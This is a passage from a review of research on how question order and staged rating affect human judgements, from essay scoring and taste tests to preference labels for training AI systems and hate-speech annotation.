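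Before using the machine, students about to work with an attractive layout rated its ease of use at about 7.3 out of 10, while those about to work with an unattractive one rated it at about 3.6. However, students rated attractive layouts slightly lower for the amount of information. After 11 tasks, the layout's looks still affected how usable students thought it was, but the delays and faulty buttons did not.

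Every student had already scored the looks and ease of use of the layout they later used. Some may have anchored on those scores or tried to stay consistent with them, which complicates the result and also matters for staged annotation. A group that skipped the first round of ratings would have shown how much those scores contributed.

A later experiment, *Is beautiful really usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012), found the opposite pattern. It used four versions of an online shop, combining attractive or unattractive looks with good or poor usability. Eighty people rated the shop before and after searching it for products. Looks did not affect how usable they thought the shop was, but usability affected how attractive they found it afterwards. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* (2019) cautions that only a handful of experimenters have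 varied looks and usability separately, so researchers have not firmly established that looks affect judged usability.

Because these findings conflict, we can't safely assume that a score for looks always raises the ratings that follow it. Raters probably rely on looks most when they have little else to go on, as the students did before they used the cash machine. They can easily check whether a poster includes the address, so an earlier score for looks should have limited influence on that answer. It is much harder to judge from a screen whether the poster would bring people to the concert, and raters may use its beauty in place of the missing evidence. Asking about fit to the brief first might make raters look for the address sooner, but they would already have seen the lettering. The interface experiments varied how attractive a design was, not whether people had to rate its looks before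 making an overall choice, so they don't show how much the rating itself adds to that first impression.

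## Whether the overall judgement is better before or after the parts

Researchers who test food on consumers have long disagreed about whether to ask how much people like a product before or after they rate its separate qualities. In a 2004 summary of the dispute, quoted in *'Liking then CATA' or 'CATA then liking'?*, Howard Moskowitz described the criticisms that rating the qualities first may bias tasters' overall liking, and that rating overall liking first may lead them to choose later ratings that justify it.

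Both criticisms apply to staged annotation. Researchers compare the two orders by different standards. Some use the scores of people who never rated the parts, while others use expert opinion or what people say they would do next. Which order appears better can depend on the standard used.

### School essays scored in both orders

The most direct comparison comes from a large scoring session for American school essays in 2005. *The Effect of Scoring Order* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011) reports scores for 257 essays by pupils aged about 11 to 14, each scored under four conditions. One group of raters gave an overall score and then scored six parts, such as ideas, organisation and word choice. A second group scored the parts first, a third gave only the overall score, and a fourth scored only the parts. The maximum for every score was 6. Two raters scored each essay in each condition, and a third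 rater scored the essay if they differed by more than a point.

| What raters scored | Parts-first | Whole-first | Whole only or parts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay as a whole | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Voice | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Sentence fluency | 3.09 | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| Word choice | 3.06 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| Conventions, such as spelling and grammar | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
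| Average of the six parts | 3.11 | 2.86 | 2.81 |

Raters who scored the whole first gave it an average of 2.77, almost the same as the 2.79 from raters who gave only an overall score. Raters who scored the parts first gave the whole an average of 3.00, significantly higher than both. Singer and LeMahieu conclude that raters who must score both the whole and the parts should score the whole first. The whole-first raters had trained on the parts and knew they would score them, but on this evidence that knowledge barely affected their average.

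Singer and LeMahieu explain the higher scores as "satisficing", or settling for evidence that is good enough. They suggest that raters look for signs of accomplishment, and that scoring six parts gives them six chances to find some. Conventions would be the exception because raters count errors there rather than look for merits.

The parts-only group is a problem for this explanation. Those raters also scored six parts without giving an overall score first, so they had the same opportunities to find merit. Yet their scores averaged 2.81, compared with 3.11 for the parts-first group. Question order can't easily account for that gap, because both groups had answered the same questions up to that point.

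A simpler possibility is that the parts-first raters were more generous. Singer and LeMahieu assigned 34 raters at random, but only six were in the parts-first group, compared with 28 in the whole-first group, and two or three lenient people could raise the average of such a small group. The statistical tests treated the 257 essays as the sample, so they don't show whether another six raters would have given similar scores. If these six were lenient, their overall scores would have been high in either order. Overall scores were below the average of the parts by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.11 points in the parts-first group and 0.09 in the whole-first group.

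The comparison groups have weaknesses too. Thirteen different raters produced the whole-only and parts-only scores three months later, in another location, and only five of them gave the overall scores. The close averages, 2.77 and 2.79, can also hide differences in how the groups ranked the essays.

The raters' comments are stronger evidence for scoring the whole first than the averages are. Eight raters thought aloud while scoring. One parts-first transcript has two single-spaced pages of reasoning about the parts, then a single sentence on the whole. Another parts-first rater said adding the overall score felt natural, "like icing on the cake". These raters seem to have summed up what they had already decided instead of judging the essay afresh. But a whole-first rater described second-guessing one set of scores because of the other, so putting the whole first does not keep the two kinds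 of score independent.

### Extra questions in taste tests

Food companies often ask tasters whether a product has too much or too little of some quality. In a 2004 experiment by Richard Popper and colleagues, some people rated only their overall liking of four dairy desserts. Others also rated qualities such as sweetness and thickness on "just-about-right" scales, which run from much too weak to much too strong. Popper and Kroll report in *Goldilocks would approve* that these questions changed the overall liking scores. Questions about the same qualities on a plain scale from low to high intensity did not have the same effect.

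Popper and Kroll suggest that a just-about-right scale makes people compare the product with an ideal, which leads them to think about why they like or dislike it. Scoring a poster's looks from 1 to 7 also requires judging how good they are. Asking whether the poster includes the address is closer to asking how sweet a dessert is, and might affect the overall choice less.

That distinction did not hold in a university cafeteria, however. In *Hedonic response sensitivity to variations in the evaluation task and culinary preparation* (2022), Galiñanes Plaza and colleagues recruited customers who had already chosen pizza for lunch. Some rated only how much they liked it, while others also rated the intensity of several qualities. Customers who answered the extra questions liked the homemade pizza less, but liking for the other two pizzas did not differ significantly between the groups. The homemade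 pizza was the favourite among people who answered one question, while those who answered several preferred a pizza that combined homemade and ready-made elements. A similar shift in preference annotation would change which output is labelled as better.

Both experiments tested the effect of adding questions rather than changing their order. Earthy and colleagues (1997) studied both, using chocolate mousses, in *Effect of Question Order on Sensory Perception and Preference*. They report that asking about sensory qualities significantly affected overall preference ratings, and that the position of the preference question also had implications for those ratings. The wine researchers interpret the same study as showing no clear difference between the two orders.

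Past taste tests give weaker evidence that position has an effect. Jefferies, Bastian and Eggett (2015), in *Questionnaire Design*, compiled 11 years of these tests and found that, for most types of product, people tended to rate overall acceptance lower when that question came later. Nobody had randomised the question's position, so the tests that asked it late may have differed in other ways. Showing people the full list of qualities before they tasted anything raised acceptance by 0.10 points on a nine-point scale, which the researchers considered too small to matter in practice.

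Tick-lists seem to have the weakest effect. In a check-all-that-apply (CATA) question, tasters tick words such as "sweet" or "fruity" without scoring anything. *Investigation of bias of hedonic scores when co-eliciting product attribute information* (Jaeger, Giacalone and colleagues, 2013) reports nine studies of products including beer, tea and crackers, which found only weak and transient evidence that tick-lists biased liking. The two orders were compared only once, with beer, and the liking scores did not differ. *Check-all-that-apply questions* likewise reports few effects from placing a tick-list before or after questions about emotions and buying intentions.

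The wine researchers made the fullest comparison of the two orders. Between October 2023 and February 2024, they ran four tastings with 66 to 103 people each. They randomly assigned about half the people to rate their liking before the tick-list and the rest to rate it afterwards. Average liking did not depend on the order in any tasting, but the researchers concluded that asking for the tick-list first helped people tell the wines apart.

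Most of that improvement was in the descriptions. In the first tasting, of red wines with different amounts of sweetener, a statistical link between wines and words emerged with 21 people when liking came first and with 15 when the tick-list came first. The third tasting included two rosé blends, each served twice under different names. People who completed the tick-list first described the identical wines similarly, while those who rated liking first did not. Identical wines should get similar descriptions, so this suggests that giving an overall verdict first can make the later descriptions less accurate.

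The evidence that the overall scores improved is weaker. With the tick-list first, liking scores separated the sweetened wines into three statistically distinct levels instead of two, and showed a marginal difference between the rosés that the other group's scores did not. In the remaining two tastings, both orders gave much the same pattern of preferences. A difference significant in one half of the tasters but not in the other may also be due to chance.

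### When people have already recorded a fault

Experiments on online reviews are much larger. *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations* (Mehr and Simmons, 2024) reports ten preregistered experiments comparing people who gave only an overall rating with people who also rated specific features. In the first, about 1,000 people imagined restaurant visits. When something had gone wrong, those who also rated the food, service, ambience and value rated the restaurant 0.30 stars higher overall, out of five. When the visit had gone well, the extra ratings made no significant difference. The same effect appeared for holiday rentals, remembered restaurant visits and taxi rides, and a gallery of mediocre paintings.

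One explanation is that rating the food reminds people that the meal was good even if the service was bad. Mehr and Simmons tested this by asking some people to rate only the good features and others only the bad ones. In an experiment on flights, dentists, bookcases and trainers, rating the bad features raised the overall score by 0.37 stars on a ten-star scale, while rating the good features raised it by 0.03. They conclude that people dislike being negative twice, so people who have already marked down the service feel free to give a kinder overall score. This resembles the subtraction that survey researchers proposed for questions about marriage and happiness.

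The higher ratings were also less informative about what people intended to do. In the last experiment, nearly 2,000 people rated a disappointing restaurant and then said how likely they were to go there or recommend it. Those who had rated its features gave it 3.43 stars out of ten on average, compared with 2.70 from those who gave only an overall rating, but they were no more willing to go. The overall rating correlated with these intentions at 0.67 when people gave it alone and at 0.56 when they rated the features as well.

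These results also weaken the case for whole-first. In the main experiments, the effect appeared even though the overall rating was above the feature ratings on the page. It also appeared when people were only told that they would rate specific features on the next page. After their first pair, whole-first annotators also know that part ratings will follow, so that order may not prevent this kind of contamination. The essay raters knew what was coming too, and their average did not rise, but they were trained markers applying a rubric and may have been less inclined to be kind.

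If annotators behave like the restaurant customers, a missing address might count less against poster A in the final choice once they have already marked it down for fit to the brief. But people may feel less need to be polite about an AI system's output than about a waiter's work, and choosing between two posters is a different task from giving one a star rating.

### Analysing reasons before choosing

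Asking people to think harder about a choice can make the choice worse by some standards. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams before rating them. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who tasted and rated the jams without listing reasons.

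A second experiment came closer to a parts-first task. Students chose university courses after reading about them, and one group had to evaluate every attribute of every course. That group's choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students given no such instruction. Wilson and Schooler proposed two explanations. Analysing reasons can draw attention to features that are easy to put into words but not very important, and evaluating many attributes can make all the options look moderately good, so that people distinguish between them less.

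The second explanation applies readily to the posters. A rater who scores each one on five qualities will probably find strengths and weaknesses in both, and may end up with a weaker preference than at first sight. This makes the judgement worse if the first impression was sound, but better if it was just a response to the lettering. Wilson and Schooler could call the considered choices worse because they took experts as the standard, but a student who likes a jam that experts rank low has not made a factual mistake.

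### The case for postponing the verdict

Advocates of structured judgement recommend assessing the parts first because this changes the overall judgement, the same effect that worries survey researchers. In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol for large decisions such as buying a company. The decision-makers first agree on a short list of qualities that matter. They then assess each one on the facts, as independently of the others as possible, and discuss the overall decision only when all the assessments are complete, unless they find something that rules the option out. The aim is to stop an early impression from influencing how people read the evidence.

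The idea of scoring the parts before the whole goes back to the 1950s, when Kahneman redesigned the interviews that the Israeli army used to assess recruits. Interviewers had previously formed a general impression of each recruit. Under his procedure, they asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before moving to the next. They then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. This overall score predicted soldiers' later performance about as well as the sum of the six trait scores, and both did much better than the old interviews.

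This is good evidence that an overall judgement can be valuable after a set of separate ratings. It does not isolate the effect of order, because the interviewers also began asking different questions. The army's overall score was also meant to predict a definite outcome, whereas no later outcome shows which of two posters was better. The protocol also depends on assessing each quality independently, ideally by different people. In most annotation projects, a single rater sees the whole poster and then scores every quality within a minute or two, so they have already formed a first impression when they start scoring.

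Other research supports breaking a judgement into parts and combining them by formula. In 2006, Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Robyn Dawes found that people rating presentations at a scientific conference agreed with one another more when they scored separate criteria than when they gave a single holistic rating. But as with the raters who saw GPT-4's suggested labels, greater agreement need not mean greater accuracy. Combining the scores by formula also replaces the rater's overall judgement instead of improving it, as the formula for the programming answers did.

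The two sides therefore often have different aims. Singer and LeMahieu want to preserve the score that raters would give without scoring the parts first, whereas Kahneman and colleagues regard that unaided impression as the source of error.

### Changing the labels on purpose

Some AI researchers go further and try to get raters to follow a rule chosen in advance more closely. Reward learning assumes that people form preferences in a particular way, and if they don't, the system can learn the wrong goal. Developers can change either the assumption or how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests the second approach, using the game-like task in which people judged paths.

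One experiment put a number beside each path for two of its three groups of subjects. One group saw the points collected so far, another saw how far the path fell short of the best possible play, and the third saw no number. Nobody told the subjects to use the numbers, but the choices of both groups who saw them fit the corresponding rule significantly better than the third group's did. Seeing a number can evidently influence a comparison. A rater who has just entered two scores for looks has similar numbers at hand, although they are the rater's own.

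Training people to follow a rule also worked, at least within the same game. When people were trained in one game and then judged paths in another, the simpler rule carried over but the more demanding one did not. The researchers suspect that learning a difficult rule and a new game in one session tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some rules in some settings.

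The researchers had designed the game, so they knew its true scoring system and could check what a program learned from the labels. Showing people either number helped the program learn goals that led to near-optimal play in most comparisons. Training people in the more demanding rule also helped. After training in the simpler rule, people's choices fitted it closely but the program still performed comparatively poorly, which shows that labels can match the developers' assumption better without producing a better system.

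The study is meant to change how people express a preference without changing their underlying goal. The two are clearly separate in a game where everyone has learned what earns points, but less so for posters, where a question about looks could affect how much a rater cares about looks.

### Whose judgement the label should record

Whether such influence is acceptable depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

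Published projects differ on this. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Coyne classes that as extension. In its early work on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic mostly let raters interpret those two words, which Coyne reads as treating their answers as evidence. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a method in which developers must state which groups of people should determine a model's verdicts, and in what proportions.

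Coyne does not discuss question order, but the three roles imply different verdicts on it. Suppose that scoring the parts first moves overall judgements towards the criteria on the developers' list:

| Role of the raters | What makes a label good | A shift towards the listed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgement | It matches what the developers would have chosen | A gain, if the list reflects their priorities |
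| Evidence about a fact | It is correct | A gain only if more labels are correct |
| Evidence about people's preferences | It reflects what those people prefer | A loss, if they would not normally judge by that list |
| Authority to decide for the public | The raters reached it independently | A loss, if the developers chose the list |

The client who ordered the jazz poster wants raters to apply the brief, so if scoring fit first makes them notice the missing address, they are doing that job better. If the client instead wants to know which poster passers-by would stop to look at, raters who have just checked the posters against the brief will predict that less well than raters who haven't, because passers-by have no brief to check.

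Even in the first case, rating the parts first doesn't necessarily improve the overall judgement. Raters can learn from a list which qualities matter to the developers, but not how much each one matters. If looks and fit get one question each, raters may give them equal weight even though the client cares far more about fit. If raters set aside a fault because they have already recorded it, as the restaurant customers seem to have done, the parts-first order moves their choices away from the client's priorities.

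Raters who speak for the public can deliberate carefully and still reach their own judgement, just as a jury can consider a case point by point and still reach its own verdict. But developers normally write the questions, which lets them influence the outcome while appearing to leave the decision to others. To address this, a representative group could choose the criteria as well. Coyne describes a similar method, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chosen to be representative selects the principles that an AI system then applies to outputs.

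The raters' role also affects how to interpret agreement between them. If scoring the parts first makes them agree more, that is encouraging when they are all supposed to apply one standard. But when they are supposed to represent a population with different tastes, the increase may mean that the questions have hidden some of the disagreement the developers wanted to record.

Many instructions leave it unclear whose views raters should apply. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, whose raters were asked to check whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told whether to apply the company's view, the community's or their own. With such instructions, changing the question order could improve labels from raters trying to follow company policy but distort labels from raters reporting their own preferences.

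Coyne recommends separating annotation by quality and choosing a role for each. Factual accuracy would call for evidence about facts, offensiveness for evidence about community standards, and style mainly for the developers' own judgement. Coyne argues that developers must also choose a role for the decision about how to weigh the qualities against each other. For the jazz poster, the client should decide whether superb lettering can make up for a missing address.

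## What experiments with raters of AI responses have found

Few experiments have tested how question order affects people who rate AI responses, and most of those changed something else at the same time. The earliest close test is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group rated individual aspects of the outputs before giving an overall rating, while another gave only an overall rating of the same outputs. Projects such as ImageReward and HelpSteer2-Preference did not have both kinds of group.

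### Checking for errors before giving an overall score

Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers rate responses to three kinds of request: summarise a news article, describe a product, and explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of workers marked each of ten possible errors as present or absent, then scored the response's overall quality from 1 to 5. The errors included factual mistakes, irrelevant material, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A second group, with no workers in common with the first, gave only the overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important.

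For almost every type of error, the checklist group's overall scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's scores did. The researchers conclude that looking for particular errors had primed the raters.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because all the error verdicts came from the checklist group. If a rater in that group wrongly believes that a product description contains a false claim, the rater marks an error and also lowers the overall score. Raters in the overall-only group may not share that belief, so their scores would not drop because of it. The correlation would therefore be higher in the checklist group even if the checklist had changed nobody's overall score. A fairer test would correlate the errors marked by half of the checklist group with the overall scores given by the other half.

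The average scores don't have this problem.

| Source of the responses | Overall score only | Checklist, then overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Reference texts | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Using the checklist moved no average by more than 0.13 points, but the top two models, Falcon and MPT, changed places. This fits the errors raters marked on the checklist. They found irrelevant material in 6.9% of Falcon's responses and 2.2% of MPT's, and Falcon did worse on seven other types of error. But the swap could be due to chance. The two models were only 0.03 points apart without the checklist and 0.11 apart with it, each average is based on about 180 responses, and the paper gives no margins of error.

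The lower places also differed between the groups. Hosking and colleagues report that the reference texts received the lowest quality scores, which is true of the checklist group, but the overall-only group placed them third.

The researchers collected both kinds of score again in a second experiment, with new responses, a shorter list of seven errors, and Llama 2 in place of the reference texts. The models ranked in the same order with and without the checklist. The checklist group scored all five slightly higher, by 0.02 to 0.11 points, whereas most of the averages in the first experiment had gone down. The two experiments therefore don't suggest that a checklist consistently raises or lowers average scores. The averages don't show how much it changed the scores of individual responses, since rises and falls can cancel out.

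The groups also differed in pay and instructions. Raters who checked for errors earned 60p for each pair of responses, twice as much as the others, because the work took longer. They read a definition of every error before they saw any response, and had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Someone who has just read that factual mistakes matter may give them more weight even without filling in a checklist. To separate the effect of reading the criteria from the effect of rating responses against them, the researchers would have needed a third group that read the same instructions but gave only an overall score.

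It is unclear whether the checklist improved the labels. Among raters who gave only an overall score, refusals lowered the score most and factual mistakes lowered it much less, so a checklist that gives facts more weight could correct a real weakness. But raters with a checklist still missed most of the factual mistakes. In the second experiment, they marked factual mistakes in 4.3% of ordinary responses, whereas the researchers found them in 20.3% of a sample they checked carefully. For responses that a model had written in a deliberately confident tone, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. Raters who have just recorded "no factual error" for a response that is confident but false may be more comfortable giving it a high overall score.

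### A response to the wrong prompt

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues also included some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave these the lower score in more than 97% of pairs.

Raters judged some responses that had been written for a different request, such as a summary of the wrong article. Such a summary can still be accurate, and the researchers instructed raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters correctly marked these responses down for relevance and did not rate them worse on repetition, formatting or refusals. However, they also reported more factual mistakes and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that raters decide early that a response is bad and then expect it to contain errors.

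Some of the extra factual mistakes may have a more ordinary cause. A rater with the right article can check a summary's claims against it, but a rater with the wrong article has to search elsewhere. This can't explain the contradictions, which a rater can judge from the response alone.

These raters filled in the checklist before giving an overall score, but this order did not prevent a halo effect in their checklist ratings. A close match between errors and overall scores is therefore ambiguous, because finding errors may have lowered the overall score, or a poor opinion of the response may have led raters to find errors.

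### Asking about several qualities together or separately

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) compared raters who answered several questions in one task with raters who answered them in separate tasks. Three systems each turned lists of facts, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into sentences. Crowdworkers judged each sentence's informativeness (whether it gave all the useful facts), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it) and overall quality.

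In the first version, workers answered all three questions in a single task. In the second, each question was a separate task, and workers who judged naturalness could not see the list of facts. Three workers rated each of 300 sentences on each of three kinds of scale: a six-point scale, magnitude estimation, and RankME. In magnitude estimation, a rater scores a sentence against a reference sentence with a fixed score, so a sentence that seems twice as good gets twice that score. RankME adds a ranking of all the sentences.

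| Scale | Naturalness and quality, together | Naturalness and quality, separately | Informativeness and quality, together | Informativeness and quality, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point | 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| RankME | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of naturalness when workers answered the questions together. When they answered them separately, that correlation disappeared and the correlation with informativeness became stronger. On the six-point scale, the two correlations swapped. The question about overall quality asked workers to consider both fluency and adequacy, so neither pattern quite matches its instructions.

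Part of the drop in the naturalness column may be because workers in the separate task judged a sentence without seeing the facts it was supposed to express. The informativeness column is easier to interpret, since workers who judged informativeness or quality saw the facts in both versions.

The rise in that column is surprising because a halo effect should make two ratings agree more when people give them together. Workers who had already recorded a missing fact under informativeness may have left it out of their overall score, as survey respondents sometimes leave out a topic they have already covered. But naturalness also had its own question, and workers evidently still counted it in their overall score.

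Noise may be a better explanation. On the six-point scale, Novikova and colleagues found that agreement between workers about overall quality was 0.02 when the questions came together and 0.41 when they came separately, where 1 is perfect agreement. With RankME, it rose from 0.10 to 0.68. If workers barely agree about a sentence's quality, their scores can't closely reflect its content. In the joint six-point task, workers barely agreed about naturalness either (0.07), yet their quality and naturalness scores correlated at 0.54, most likely because the same person gave both.

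This is fairly strong evidence that an overall rating can mean something different when raters also rate the parts in the same task. It does not show which question was responsible. Novikova and colleagues did not vary the order of the three questions, so putting overall quality first might have solved the problem or made no difference. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) explains that the organisers of a competition between text-generation systems collected ratings of quality and naturalness separately to keep the correlation between them low.

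Anchoring may account for some of the high agreement that magnitude estimation produces, because the scale comes with a reference sentence. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 crowdworkers rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Some also saw a standard reply with a score of 100 for both qualities. Their scores were closer to 100 than the other workers' scores, and they generally agreed with one another more. Anchoring can't account for the improvement from asking questions separately, because that also appeared on the six-point scale, which had no reference sentence. All 77 workers rated both qualities, so the study can't show whether rating readability affected the coherence scores.

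### A large study that found almost no effect of position

The best evidence against a strong order effect comes from questions about what people want from AI in general. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Participants first rated the importance of eight attributes of AI responses, including factual accuracy, safety and creativity, using sliders from 0 to 100 shown in random order. They then talked to several language models and rated the responses.

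A question's position in the list made very little difference to participants' answers. The largest average shift relative to first position was 1.4 points, at seventh position, and a joint test of all the positions was not significant. With 1,396 participants, the estimates are precise enough that an average shift of 3 points or more is unlikely at any position. By comparison, the standard deviation of participants' answers about a single attribute was typically 14 to 26 points.

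A long list of questions does not by itself raise or lower later answers much, even though a rater who has grown tired or careless by the seventh question might be expected to answer differently.

The result is weaker evidence about how one particular question affects another, because the analysis pooled all eight attributes. If a question about safety made accuracy seem more important and creativity less so, the two shifts would cancel out. Many answers were also close to the top of the scale, with averages of 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factual accuracy, which left little room for an increase. In addition, none of the eight questions asked for an overall judgement that would sum up the other answers.

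An importance rating also differs from a preference. People can say they value accuracy without looking at any responses, and most have probably valued it for years. To choose between two responses, they have to decide how much accuracy should count against clarity or length in this case, and a recent question might affect that decision. Someone can rate both beauty and accuracy at 90 and still not know which of the two jazz posters to pick.

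The rest of the study supports this distinction. Chen and colleagues matched seven of the attributes with features they could measure in the text, such as the number of safety caveats. On average, participants who gave an attribute a higher priority did not clearly reward the matching feature more. Longer responses received considerably higher ratings, although no question had mentioned length. Stated priorities were somewhat related to behaviour, because participants gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had perceived as strong on the attributes they themselves valued. But adding the priorities to a statistical model did not noticeably improve its predictions of which response a person would rate higher.

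PRISM can't show whether the importance questions affected the later ratings. Every participant answered those questions before seeing a response, so there was no group that gave only overall ratings. The strong link between ratings and response length at least suggests that people don't confine themselves to the qualities they have just considered.

### The missing comparison for preference labels

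Two searches of recent preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned raters of AI responses to judge either the parts or the whole first and then compared their preference labels. Such an experiment may exist, but without it there is little direct evidence on helpfulness. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores based on how happy raters would be to receive a response, which is close to helpfulness, but their raters did not choose between responses and none gave the overall score first. Researchers have also varied the arrangement of questions in hate speech labelling experiments, where the label concerns harm.

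Other recent studies vary the form of the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each person scored their share of the responses individually from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same responses in pairs. A person's comparison matched their own scores in only 60% of cases, counting ties as a separate answer. The difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair correlated at 0.55 with the direction and strength of the preference.

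In HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters scored the responses and chose between them in one task, the equivalent correlation was 0.90. Carry-over from the scores to the choice may explain some of the gap between 0.55 and 0.90, but NVIDIA's averaging and filtering probably account for part of it. The 0.55 also includes ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared two formats rather than two orders, so their figures can't separate these causes.

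*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later experiment with random assignment. In it, 51 lawyers judged legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. For each of 30 tasks, a lawyer either scored the documents against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, with a random starting point. Direct comparisons favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and rubric totals did so 54.2% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A comparison also took less than half as long as scoring one document.

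The better documents were usually longer, which may weaken this apparent evidence for overall judgements. When the researchers reversed the difference in length for 300 pairs, they estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The lawyers may have been recognising thorough work or rewarding length itself. The study also doesn't show how filling in a rubric affects a later overall preference, because a rubric total is a sum of part scores and no lawyer gave an overall preference after filling in the rubric for the same task. Yang and colleagues leave the use of a rubric to prepare for a comparison to future research.

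Researchers still use the parts-first order. In the project on programming answers, Itzhak and colleagues asked the six students who helped to check the AI judges for seven verdicts on separate qualities, then for an overall preference. They randomised which answer came first in half of the assignments, but all 72 overall preferences came after the questions about separate qualities. If the seven verdicts influenced the students' overall preferences, the human standard for judging the AI would contain that influence too.

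## How questions about harm and helpfulness affect each other

Raters usually answer a question about harm with yes or no, so an earlier question can change the label only when a response is borderline. When harmful responses are rare, a small shift affects a large share of the harmful labels. In one project, people marked 53% of a language model's responses as harmful before safety training and 2.5% afterwards. A shift of one percentage point would change the first figure by about a fiftieth and the second by two-fifths.

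Questions about harm often appear alongside questions about helpfulness, although a clear and accurate answer to a dangerous request scores well on helpfulness and badly on harm. Nobody seems to have randomised the order of these two questions, but researchers have randomised the order of two questions about harm.

### Five ways to ask about the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean its members, and offensive language as language that is highly offensive to some people but falls short of hate speech. They took the tweets from an older collection and deliberately included many on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so order may have mattered more than it would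 for ordinary tweets.

Kern and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs and up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet under each design. The researchers then trained BERT, a language model often used to sort text, separately on each design's labels and tested it on other tweets with labels from all five designs. The table gives its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it.

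| Screen design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
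| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Putting the hate speech and offensive language labels on one screen made the largest difference to offensive language, lowering its rate by about 7 percentage points compared with asking on two successive screens. Annotators could tick both labels, but Kern and colleagues suggest that some may have settled for one. Hate speech always came first in the list, which could have mattered too, and the researchers regret not testing the reverse order. Seeing the labels together may also have made people exaggerate the distinction between them.

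The hate speech rates fit that last explanation. They were lowest when the two labels appeared on the same screen, higher when the questions came one after the other for each tweet, and highest when annotators answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other. When a milder label is nearby, people may reserve the stronger one for the worst cases. If so, a form that lists "rude" beside "harmful" could produce fewer "harmful" labels than one that asks about harm alone.

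Reversing the two questions for each tweet had much less effect. Annotators labeled tweets as offensive at almost the same rate in either order, and labeled them as hate speech 1.4 percentage points less often when that question came second. Kern and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant (t = 5.93). That seems high, since a simple calculation treating every label as independent gives about 2. Allowing for annotators' individual habits would normally lower the t-statistic, although having the same tweets in both groups could raise it. The 1.4-point difference is therefore weak evidence of an order effect.

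When annotators went through all their tweets twice, both labels were less common on the second pass. Offensive language fell from 59.0% to 54.4% and hate speech from 33.5% to 31.8%. By then annotators had labelled up to 50 tweets, so boredom or fatigue may have caused the drop rather than the earlier question.

The models differed less than the labels did. The model trained on single-screen labels did worst on offensive language, but its labels weren't necessarily worse. Its annotators marked fewer tweets as offensive than annotators in the other four designs, which supplied four-fifths of the test labels. For hate speech, the widest gap between any two designs was 0.023, between the two question orders. Models did no better when their training and test labels came from the same design. Kern and colleagues conclude that none of the five designs was clearly best and recommend using a mixture.

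### When the first answer decides the next question

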